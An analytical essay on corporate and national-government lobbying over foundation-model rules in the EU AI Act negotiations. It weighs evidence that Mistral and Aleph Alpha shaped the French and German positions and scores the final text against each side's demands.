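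Microsoft asked negotiators to remove the Parliament's references to independent experts and to exempt models that developers had not placed on the market. The US government sent European policymakers suggested edits in August 2023, according to a Politico report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. One edit would have required the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. In a September 2022 non-paper, the US government had warned that risk-management duties for every provider of general-purpose AI would be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

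The developers also wanted to disclose less. Microsoft called the duty to summarise copyrighted training data "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Google and Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact, while Microsoft wanted the Act to refer to energy efficiency instead. Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people about AI to cover only images, audio and video, while Google wanted it to cover only deepfakes. Either change would have exempted text-only chatbots.

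Meta sent governments its own 134-page version of the four-column document. The fourth column, which normally holds draft compromises, was headed "Meta's suggestion" and gave the company's wording for dozens of provisions, with reasons. A sympathetic official could easily have copied a clause. The document does not show that anyone did, but researchers can check whether unusual wording appeared first in Meta's column and then in a later draft, which would be strong evidence of a link.

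Corporate Europe Observatory obtained these trilogue papers from the Swedish government. They show what companies were willing to send to a national government in writing, but their private messages to the French or German government could have been quite different.

### The companies' reasons

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2023) gave an example of why it wanted the EU to regulate uses rather than models. A skin cancer detector has to account for a patient's skin colour, but a recruitment tool must ignore an applicant's. If both use the same foundation model, its developer can't decide in advance whether sensitivity to skin colour is a fault.

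That is a good argument against asking developers to assess every possible case of discrimination. It is weaker for dangers that hardly depend on the product, such as a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon. Google partly accepted this, writing in its October paper that the Act should remain open to "certain non use-specific risks". Google and the Parliament therefore disagreed more about who should define and check for the dangers than about whether models could be dangerous in themselves.

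Google's case against a computing threshold was also partly convincing. Two developers can use the same amount of computing power even if only one of them cleans its training data and tests for safety. Google also pointed out that smaller models such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well, and the Spanish presidency had similar doubts about using computing power as a proxy. But Google admitted that the performance tests it preferred were not yet established. Adopting its proposal would have left the upper tier without a usable definition until experts and companies agreed on one.

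On outside testing, Google argued that red-teaming had no settled standards and too few qualified testers. It also warned that testers might learn the secrets of several competing developers, and that publishing weaknesses would help attackers. It suggested that companies disclose their testing methods but not the results. The shortage of testers was a practical problem that officials could have recognised without prompting from industry. The concern about secrets is a weaker argument against outside testing, since a law can require testers to keep results confidential.

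Shortly after the Parliament adopted its mandate, about 150 European companies warned in an open letter of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap with the United States. René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg organised the letter with Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the AI start-up Mistral. Opposition to the Parliament's text therefore extended beyond American technology companies, although some of the letter's organisers had an interest in European AI developers.

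### Where companies disagreed

Companies that build models and companies that use them had conflicting interests over who should carry the duties. In September 2022 BSA, a software association founded by Microsoft, organised a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign, and that the alliance had advised its members not to. It saw no benefit for small firms, which would have to do the compliance work that developers avoided.

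Allied for Startups signed DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sponsor Allied for Startups, but it says that it consults its member associations on every position and that the proposed duties would also have applied to many European start-ups. Its sponsors' interests and its members' interests are both plausible reasons for its signature. The joint call presents its signatories as representing developers, deployers and users of AI alike, which hides the question of who should bear the duties.

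The large companies also disagreed about which institution's text to build on. Microsoft preferred the Parliament's "more targeted approach" because it thought the Council's version would treat too many harmless systems as high-risk. Google thought the Council's focus on uses fitted the Act better. Bitkom also preferred to start from the Council's text, and wanted foundation models removed from the Act. It cited in support a German government statement and a non-paper from France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland. These governments were already questioning the Parliament's approach by October 2023.

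Open-source developers wanted something different. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published joint proposals for proportional requirements that took account of how a model was developed and released. Stability AI accepted "robust oversight" of commercially released models in *Grassroots innovation in open models*, but wanted room for independent researchers to share theirs. This was much closer to what some NGOs wanted than to Bitkom's position.

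### The groups that wanted duties on models

NGOs, academics, rightsholders and AI safety groups all pressed for rules on foundation models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre that itself supported such rules, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the European creative sector among the supporters, along with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi had once joined a short-lived Google advisory council, and Schyns includes him among experts with ties to the company. His support for regulating models shows that a person's position can't be inferred from a link to a company.

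These groups had different aims. EDRi's Sarah Chander said that the Parliament's mandate covered foundation models only "to a limited extent". Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) called for transparency and a balanced approach tailored to foundation models. Rightsholders had a commercial interest in learning whose work developers had used. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* urged negotiators to cover any general-purpose system, not just the language and image models then in the news, and to allow for the special nature of open-source development.

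Safety groups concentrated on the most powerful models. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) made four proposals for regulating frontier models on behalf of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on catastrophic risks. Bas also supplied paragraphs that negotiators could insert into the Act. Meta offered ready-made wording too, but its 134 pages required far more staff.

Like industry, some supporters of regulation in civil society wanted to reduce the duties the Parliament had proposed for smaller developers. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Open Future, warned that requiring quality management systems and ten years of document retention would deter open-source projects and strengthen the largest companies. It proposed applying basic duties to all foundation models in use and the rest of Article 28b only to those on the market. The former Estonian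 president Kersti Kaljulaid argued that tiered rules would allow competitors to the major AI companies to emerge.

| Who | Which models should have duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Bitkom | None; regulate directly usable general-purpose applications |
| Google, September 2023 | The most capable models, when used for high-risk purposes |
| Google, October 2023 | A code of practice for the most advanced models; any extra tier based on performance |
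| Microsoft, October 2023 | Only the most capable models |
| Stability AI | Sufficiently capable and versatile models, with most oversight for commercial ones |
| Open Future | All foundation models in use, with full duties for those on the market |
| Mozilla | Any general-purpose system without one specific purpose |

Civil society had less access to decision-makers than business did. It accounted for about one in ten MEP meetings in 2023, and its representatives told Schyns they found the Parliament more receptive than the Council. Academics had even less contact with the top of the Commission, with one meeting out of 97. A few well-known organisations had more access. BEUC, for example, ranked second among MEPs' visitors.

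Their funding is harder to compare. Corporate Europe Observatory says that rights groups have much less money and staff than the technology companies, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible if the comparison is with Google or Meta, but it may not hold for every business group, since citizen groups in Dür and colleagues' sample had more staff than business associations. Rightsholders include large commercial publishers and record companies, so some of this side's demands also had corporate money behind them.

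The day before the trilogue of 24 October, Lexology's newsletter *AI Act on the horizon* (2023) reported that business and civil society had each published letters complaining that the draft favoured the other.

### What Microsoft's paper of 13 October shows

Microsoft asked national governments, in an "updated position" dated 13 October 2023, to focus the Act "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory says the tiered approach became public on 17 October and concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues.

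The dates don't support that conclusion. The Commission suggested two tiers at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, and Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relayed press reports of the proposal on 3 October. Those reports already mentioned outside audits for the upper tier and size as a possible way to define it. On 6 October, Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023) reported that negotiators backed extra constraints on the largest systems. One of the Parliament's rapporteurs said publicly that the institutions were converging on foundation models, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

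Anyone who followed the news could therefore have written Microsoft's sentence. The more detailed plan, with three groups of providers, came out later, and InCyber's *AI Act towards three-tiered generative AI regulation* (2023) traces it to a Bloomberg report of 18 October. Microsoft's sentence contains nothing specific to that plan, such as the separate duties for systems used at scale. It also fits the company's wider policy. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) summarises a document from later that month in which Microsoft supported licensing of frontier models around the world.

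Open Future, a think tank, noticed that the Commission's two tiers resembled its own proposal, published in July. That resemblance doesn't show that Open Future had seen a secret draft, and a similar resemblance in Microsoft's paper wouldn't show that Microsoft had seen one either.

Microsoft may still have had inside information. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning found that trilogue documents circulate widely among well-connected groups in Brussels, and one unnamed technology expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft's lobbyists "detect everything". Google's October paper is a more promising lead because it uses the presidency's terms, "very capable foundation models" and general-purpose systems "at scale". If Google wrote the paper before 17 October, it had probably seen a draft or heard a detailed account of one. But the paper is dated only by month, and Corporate Europe Observatory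 places it "a couple of days later" than Microsoft's.

Smaller developers had details of the plan by the day of the fourth trilogue. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement dated 24 October, describes a report that the Spanish presidency had circulated and the three tiers it proposed. The German start-ups Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic issued the statement with the forum.

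## Testing whether lobbying caused the change of course in late 2023

IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that the negotiations were on schedule until November 2023. Then France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Four weeks later they accepted a deal that contained some. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against such rules, and campaign groups attribute the governments' opposition to them. But the governments had reasons of their own, so the companies' influence is hard to isolate.

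### The breakdown

Sources disagree by a day about when the talks broke down. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, at which governments opposed any rules for foundation models and the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. IAPP places the clash at a technical meeting on 10 November. There were probably two meetings, since the Parliament doesn't negotiate in Council working parties. If so, the governments objected on 9 November and the Parliament's team walked out the next day. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) reports that the team left because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate.

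Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, said he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance when he left the room. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that he put it at 50 per cent by the following Wednesday. By then the Spanish presidency was mediating directly with the governments that had objected. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called foundation models the "most difficult" of three disputes. The others were police use of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and how to divide enforcement between national and EU authorities. Tudorache said the three were interlinked and negotiators had to solve them in parallel.

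On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a joint non-paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn, but noted that the governments had been distancing themselves from the Spanish approach for weeks. By October, France had already joined four smaller countries in a paper questioning the Parliament's text. The change was therefore more gradual than the walkout suggested, and any lobbying that caused it must have begun before November.

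### What the three governments proposed

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany argued that risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products that people can use directly, but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the foundation models on which these products are built.

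The mandatory part was a model card, a document explaining how a model works and its capabilities and limits. As examples of what developers already published, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations if transparency required it.

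Developers would face no sanctions at first. If they repeatedly broke their transparency commitments during an observation period and failed to correct the problem, the EU could create penalties after studying the failures and assessing the impact. A developer that published no model card in the first year would have broken a mandatory rule without legal penalty.

The governments also opposed dividing foundation models into two tiers. Their opposition is surprising if they only wanted to protect small European companies, because a high enough threshold would have put the heaviest duties on large American developers.

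An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Euractiv describes France as the source of the opposition, supported by Germany and Italy.

### From the non-paper to the deal

On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept two tiers but under which the most powerful models would face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reports that members of the Parliament discussed it with senior Commission and Council officials two days later, and that two officials who attended expected talks to continue on that basis.

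Members of the Parliament on both the left and the right resisted. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had already told TIME that having almost no rules for smaller models and perhaps transparency for bigger ones was "an absolute no go".

Another technical meeting ended without progress on 27 November. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only alongside basic information duties and binding rules for models with systemic risk. They wanted those rules to cover cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

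The presidency's refusal on 27 November may have been a bargaining position while it waited for the ambassadors. Its draft articles, dated the next day, gave developers of the largest models binding duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. By 1 December the ambassadors had given the presidency a revised mandate that included a computing threshold for the upper tier. France, Germany and Italy had therefore lost their fight in the Council against tiers before the last trilogue began.

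That trilogue started on Wednesday 6 December and ran over two rounds until late on Friday (Eunews, 2023). Disputes over other subjects, not foundation models, kept the negotiators there until the end. Agence Europe reports that they spent the last day on prohibited uses of AI and on national security, and IAPP cites a report of "strong disagreement" over law enforcement in the closing hours. The Parliament gave up its complete ban on real-time biometric identification in public places. Police may use the technology for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks or finding victims, subject to prior authorisation and an assessment of the risk to fundamental rights.

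France was still not satisfied. Access Now's *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal* quotes a statement to Politico in which the French government promised to "continue discussions" so that the final text would preserve the capacity for innovation.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Mistral was founded in April 2023. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it had only 22 employees just over two months later, but its representatives had already met the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI company, to a dinner at the Élysée Palace.

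Mistral's best-known connection to the French government was Cédric O. He advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and was the minister responsible for it from 2019 to May 2022. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary inquiry, describes him as later a cofounder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and its public affairs adviser until February 2024. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in summer 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

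O's public position changed after he left government. As a minister in 2022 he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different AI rules in Europe and the United States. In October 2023 he warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. It credits him with an "outsized role" in the French position but doesn't identify a meeting at which he pressed a minister on the Act.

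He also had a formal channel to the government. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a committee that advised it on generative AI from September 2023. Meta and Google had members on the same committee.

Aleph Alpha's contacts are better documented. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings that the company held between June and November 2023 with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat and met the whole government. In papers obtained by the German campaign group LobbyControl, the company asks ministers to regulate applications of AI but not models.

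Germany was also a customer and promoter of Aleph Alpha. The state of Baden-Württemberg used the company's technology in its administration, and Wissing wanted the federal government to adopt the same system. The company's investors included SAP and Bosch (Fortune, 2023). Habeck joined the November press conference where Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding. The real investment may have been much smaller. Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*, a business directory entry that relies on Wikipedia, says that only about €110 million was equity and the rest was research funding and promised orders.

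In late October the French, German and Italian economy ministers met in Rome, where they also talked to technology companies. Afterwards Robert Habeck, the German minister, called for "innovation-friendly" regulation that included general-purpose AI.

#### The companies' defence

Both companies stated their positions publicly. Mensch told TIME that rules for applications were the only kind regulators could enforce. He also called them Europe's only protection against "US regulatory capture", since he expected rules on models to favour the large American companies already in the market. Andrulis said at an October event with Habeck that there was no need to regulate "foundational technology at all". Aleph Alpha said it had taken part in public hearings and advised lawmakers on how language models work.

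It is normal for companies to tell governments what a law would cost them, and a start-up does have fewer lawyers than Google. But that disadvantage is a stronger argument against the Parliament's single tier than against tiers that would have exempted smaller models from the demanding duties.

### What lobbying should have left behind

Evidence helps to identify a cause only if it would be less likely under the other explanations. This can be written as a ratio:

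strength of evidence = P(E | lobbying changed the position) / P(E | it did not)

P means probability and E is the piece of evidence. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence is almost no help in deciding whether lobbying caused the change. Suppose a German economy minister would meet Aleph Alpha in 90 per cent of cases where its lobbying changed government policy, and in 80 per cent of cases where the government would have taken the same position anyway. These invented numbers give a ratio of about 1.1, so records of the meetings should barely change anyone's mind, however many there are.

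If Mistral and Aleph Alpha moved their governments, five things should be visible:

1. The governments accepted duties on models before the companies lobbied them.
2. The companies reached decision-makers before the position changed.
3. Officials considered the companies' arguments when deciding what to do.
4. The governments adopted wording or demands that were specific to the companies.
5. Governments without a similar company at home were less likely to object.

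The first is partly visible in France. In May 2022, before Mistral existed, France proposed duties for general-purpose AI while it held the Council presidency. The comparison is imperfect because a presidency drafts compromises for all 27 governments and may not be proposing what it wants itself. A French spokesperson told TIME that the country had favoured "proportionate and balanced regulation" since the beginning. Still, it would have been odd for a government that firmly objected to regulating general-purpose AI to propose doing so.

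The second is clearly visible but weak, as the ratio shows. One much-quoted remark is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it doesn't mention the AI Act and may have been about funding. After the Élysée dinner, Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote of saying something one week and seeing the state announce something based on it the next. He posted this in mid-June 2023, the month in which Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions".

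There is better evidence for the third. According to a report by the French campaign group Observatoire des multinationales, German ministries discussed each of Aleph Alpha's arguments against regulating models. This shows that the arguments reached the people preparing Germany's position. Showing that they changed that position would require a ministry paper that supported duties on models before Aleph Alpha's submission and a later one that rejected them for the reasons the company gave.

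The fourth, evidence of copying, is mostly missing. "Regulate uses, not models" was also Bitkom's position and the basis of the Commission's original proposal, so it is weak evidence of copying from a company. A company paper from before 18 November that combined compulsory model cards, reporting by other companies and delayed sanctions would be much stronger evidence, but Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't cite one.

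France's final objections in January 2024, to the copyright rules and the computing threshold, match Mistral's position more closely. Mensch had publicly opposed having to disclose training data two months earlier. But Google, Meta and Microsoft had also objected to the copyright summary, so the match doesn't show that Mistral in particular influenced France.

Italy is a problem for the fifth point. It signed the non-paper even though none of these accounts names an Italian developer in a role like Mistral's. Italy may have joined to support two larger allies, so its signature doesn't rule out influence by French and German companies. But it shows that a government could take this position without a well-connected start-up asking for it.

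### Industrial policy or principle

The strongest rival explanation is that France and Germany already wanted AI companies of their own. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings, an internal German economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry more "visible" in AI. In August Germany announced that it would nearly double public funding for AI research, to almost €1 billion over two years. After a joint cabinet meeting in October, Scholz said that France and Germany didn't want to affect "the development of models in Europe".

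However, wanting a European AI industry does not require opposing these duties. The Commission also worried about dependence. Its briefing for a 2023 meeting with Mistral noted that 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. The Commission still proposed tiers with stricter rules for the most capable models. Something must have persuaded the French and German governments that such rules would hurt their companies, and the companies were an obvious source of that view. A German spokesperson told TIME that early regulation would be particularly harmful to companies "at the forefront" of developing these systems.

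Other sources could have supplied the same argument, including Bitkom and the open letter that about 150 European companies had signed in June. The case that industry in general had influence is therefore stronger than the case that two particular start-ups did.

A principled preference for regulating uses would explain, as industrial policy doesn't, why the three governments opposed both tiers, including one that might have burdened mainly American companies. The Council's 2022 mandate had also put duties on systems rather than models. Mensch suggested in a November interview that regulators should concentrate on the most powerful models, so the governments went further than he did by opposing both tiers. The governments may also have hoped that Mistral and Aleph Alpha would soon be large enough to enter the upper tier.

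But a principled objection doesn't explain why France kept arguing over the exact threshold after accepting that there would be one. The non-paper also repeatedly mentions innovation and European competitors, which would be unnecessary if the objection were only about where risk arises.

The table grades how well each piece of evidence separates company lobbying from these two rivals.

| Evidence | From existing industrial policy | From a preference for regulating uses |
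|---|---|---|
| Meetings with ministers | Poorly | Poorly |
| O's change of position | Poorly | Slightly |
| France's 2022 proposal | Poorly | Fairly well |
| German ministries' discussion of Aleph Alpha's arguments | Slightly | Slightly |
| Opposition to two tiers | Slightly, against lobbying | Slightly, against lobbying |
| Italy's support | Slightly, against lobbying | Slightly, against lobbying |
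| France's objections in January 2024 | Poorly | Fairly well |

Most plausibly, the companies gave governments already committed to a European AI industry a specific reason to oppose the model rules, and made the issue more urgent. That would count as influence. They are less likely to have changed the minds of governments that were otherwise content with the rules. The evidence in the table doesn't rule out that France and Germany would have objected anyway, perhaps later or less firmly.

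Statements by negotiators don't settle whether lobbying caused the change. Tudorache spoke of "strong forces at play", and one of the Parliament's lead negotiators said in November that companies had lobbied national governments heavily. They were close enough to know, but they were also arguing with those governments, and blaming corporate pressure made the governments' objections look less legitimate.

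### Two studies of the negotiations

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, tries to explain the same shift. It divides the period from June 2022 to December 2023 into three stages and compares companies' demands with the text at each stage. Wang asks why the Parliament adopted strict rules in June 2023 even though American companies had lobbied intensively earlier that year, and why the rules softened only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha became active.

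Wang examines three reasons why the smaller companies might have done better. The first is that they had privileged access to their own governments, and Wang finds that the evidence supports this. The second is that they lobbied differently or offered different information. Wang rejects this because both groups used private meetings and the media, and both warned about European competitiveness. The third is that politicians found them more credible because they were European firms competing with large American companies. Wang finds only indirect signs of this and says that testing it would require interviews with decision-makers.

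The thesis is useful because it rejects one of its own explanations, but its central comparison is weak. American companies failed to persuade the Parliament in spring, but that doesn't show they would have failed with the Council in autumn. Wang also credits pressure from technology companies and trade associations, including Google and Microsoft, with softening the Council's text in September 2022, so the large companies were not as ineffective as the puzzle suggests.

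The claim that the start-ups had exclusive access is also doubtful. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments, but many governments kept no public record of such meetings. Much of Wang's evidence on access comes from the work of Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner groups, and Corporate Europe Observatory says that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met heads of state. The start-ups may still have had warmer relations with their governments than the American companies did.

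*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) uses process tracing to study how the protection of fundamental rights rose and fell across the whole Act. In the abstract of the earlier version, Palmiotto (2024) reports that the Parliament strengthened rights safeguards during the trilogues. The Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, which Palmiotto attributes to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority in those areas.

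This makes it hard to describe the trilogues as a general defeat for the Parliament. The Parliament's announcement of the deal listed bans on social scoring and manipulative AI, and people's right to complain and receive explanations. Palmiotto's findings also show that the Council could win major concessions for reasons unrelated to AI start-ups, so a concession to governments isn't necessarily evidence of company lobbying. But the study concerns rights protection in general and doesn't examine what Mistral or Aleph Alpha did.

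### Why the governments settled for less

The three governments accepted a law that was lighter than the Parliament's version but still had two tiers and placed binding duties, backed by fines, on developers of the largest models. If company lobbying had controlled the governments' position, and the governments had controlled the outcome, they would have had no reason to accept such a law.

The simplest explanation is that the three countries didn't control the outcome. They needed a fourth country to block a deal in the Council, and the Parliament could reject any text that contained only codes of conduct. By 27 November, the Parliament's negotiators had accepted a code as part of the solution, which let the governments back down without losing everything.

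Time pressure also pushed both sides to settle. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) and TIME point to the European elections, and TIME reports that missing a February 2024 deadline could have delayed the law until early 2025. This helps explain the deal, but not why the three governments objected. It also does not clearly explain who gave way. Delay would have been worse for those who most wanted binding rules, which should have weakened the Parliament, yet the Parliament kept duties for the largest models.

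That might be because the Parliament conceded exceptions for police use of biometrics in return for firmer rules on models. The negotiators had said the disputes were linked, and each side ended up with something it wanted. But neither Tudorache nor Zenner described such an exchange, and one would expect the same results if each side had fought hardest for what it valued most.

The timing further limits this explanation. The ambassadors had accepted an upper tier by 1 December, before the final bargaining over police powers. A trade in the last session could explain later changes, such as the lower computing threshold, but not the tier itself, unless the governments had already planned the trade.

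The companies may also have needed less than they had asked for. Mensch later called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory reported in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. If officials knew this in December, they could accept duties for the upper tier without immediately imposing them on either company. The companies' satisfaction is evidence that the outcome suited them, but they would probably have been about as satisfied if their lobbying had not caused it.

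### Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, and what came later

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The deal embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as an alternative to American companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the negotiations on the AI Act. According to Bertuzzi, many people involved in the Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

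Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory reports the request but offers no document showing that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. The two companies' aims also differed. Microsoft had asked governments in October to focus on the most capable models, while France and its allies opposed a separate tier for them. Microsoft may have lobbied less because the governments were already resisting the Parliament's text. A partnership the companies signed in February is poor evidence that they had an arrangement in November.

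Mistral has kept developing models and lobbying for lighter rules. In 2025 it joined Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML in asking for a two-year pause of the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. It also wants Germany to apply the Act with little bureaucracy, according to its entry in the Bundestag lobby register's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026). O has left to run a company that makes AI products for education using other developers' models. He told the French inquiry in May 2026 that Europe could not defend its values through regulation alone and needed companies able to compete with the Americans, and gave Mistral's investment in its own computing infrastructure as an example.

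Aleph Alpha, by contrast, had moved by July 2025 from developing frontier models to selling AI services to businesses, including adapted versions of other companies' models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*). It planned to sign the parts of the Code of Practice on transparency and copyright but not the part on systemic risk. In July 2026 it was still listed in the Bundestag lobby register (2026) as seeking simple and uniform application of the Act. Germany had defended the company in 2023 as a future competitor to OpenAI, but the duties for the largest models now matter much less to its business.

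## Scoring the final text against each side's demands

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the December 2023 deal a "major victory" for the developers of the most advanced AI. The journalist Huang reported that the EU had "loosened up the AI rules" after France, Germany and Italy objected. Both verdicts make sense if the final Act is compared with the Parliament's mandate. But if the negotiations had failed, model developers would have had no new duties. Compared with that outcome, the Act was a defeat for any company that wanted no new duties.

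### One invented issue, two different winners

Suppose a scale measures how strict a duty is, from 0 (no duty) to 100 (very strict). Business wants 10, citizen groups want 100, the Parliament's mandate is 80 and the outcome is 50. The formula that Dür and colleagues used for EU lobbying works with any reference point:

score = |position − reference point| − |position − outcome|

| Reference point | Business | Citizen groups |
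|---|---|---|
| No duties (0) | 10 − 40 = −30 | 100 − 50 = +50 |
| Parliament's mandate (80) | 70 − 40 = +30 | 20 − 50 = −30 |

The final text is 40 points from what business wanted and 50 points from what citizen groups wanted, whichever alternative it is compared with. Having no law mostly suited business, so the law left it worse off, but the Parliament's version would have been worse still.

The score needs a reference point because two actors can end up equally close to the outcome even though one gained and the other lost. In an example from Dür and colleagues, one actor wants 20, another wants 50 and the outcome is 35, so both are 15 points away. If the policy would have stayed at 20 without a deal, the first actor lost something it already had and the second gained.

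They also tested a measure that gives extra credit for being close to the outcome. In the invented issue, business scores 0.5 and citizen groups score 1.0 when the starting point is no duties. When the starting point is the mandate, business scores 0.93 and citizen groups score 0.47, so the winner still depends on the starting point.

### When each reference point is the right one

"No duties" is the right baseline for judging whether an actor was better off with the Act than without it. Dür and colleagues chose this kind of baseline because they wanted to measure success over the whole legislative process. In their data, the outcome was within ten points of that baseline on 27 per cent of issues, so little or no change was a real possibility, as it was for the AI Act after the talks broke down in November 2023.

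The Parliament's mandate is the better reference point for the late stage, but some retreat from it was likely even without lobbying. If the Council's mandate in the invented issue were 40, splitting the difference would give 60. Measured from 60, business scores only 50 − 40 = +10, so two-thirds of its apparent gain would be expected from ordinary bargaining.

For the last ten days of negotiations, the Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November is more useful than either. Critics sometimes judge the Act against the law they think the EU should have passed. Verfassungsblog (2023), for example, argued that it should have required red-teaming and other safeguards against abuse for all foundation models. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether the rules are adequate, but it does not show who gained from the negotiations.

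### Putting numbers on seven duties

The scores for the real duties are illustrative and do not come from a published study. Another person could defend different numbers. On every scale, 0 means no new duty.

| Duty | Other points on the scale | Parliament's mandate | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 25: voluntary code for the most advanced models; 50: binding for the most capable; 100: binding for all | 100 | 50 |
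| Outside testing | 25: last resort; 50: named as a suitable method; 75: assessments by a public body; 100: regular and compulsory | 50 | 25 |
| Training data summary | 50: generative models; 75: all models, in general terms; 100: all models, in full detail | 50 | 75 |
| Energy use | 50: report it; 100: report and reduce it | 100 | 50 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 25: deepfakes; 50: images, audio and video; 100: text as well | 100 | 100 |
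| Duties for open-source models | 50: full duties only for the most capable; 100: no exemption | 100 | 50 |
| Incident reporting | 50: most capable models; 100: all models | 0 | 50 |

Some of these scores are generous. The Parliament's text scores 100 on energy, although it suspended the duty to reduce energy use until technical standards were available. The final Act scores 100 for telling people about AI because the duty survived for text chatbots, even though it is now in the Act's general transparency rules rather than the chapter on models.

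The scoring omits the computing threshold because the two sides disagreed about how to define the upper tier, not only how strict it should be. Google wanted to define it by performance tests, while Bas wanted to use computing power, at least at first. The Parliament's mandate had no upper tier to compare with the result. The Council of the EU's November draft based the tier partly on capabilities assessed with tools such as benchmarks, then presumed that models above a computing threshold had those capabilities. The final Act kept this combination, which gave both sides something they wanted.

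#### What each actor wanted

| Duty | Microsoft | Google | Mistral | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Outside testing | 0 | 25 | Missing | 75 |
| Training data summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | Missing |
| Energy use | 50 | 0 | Missing | Missing |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 50 | 25 | Missing | Missing |
| Duties for open-source models | Missing | Missing | Missing | 50 |
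| Incident reporting | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

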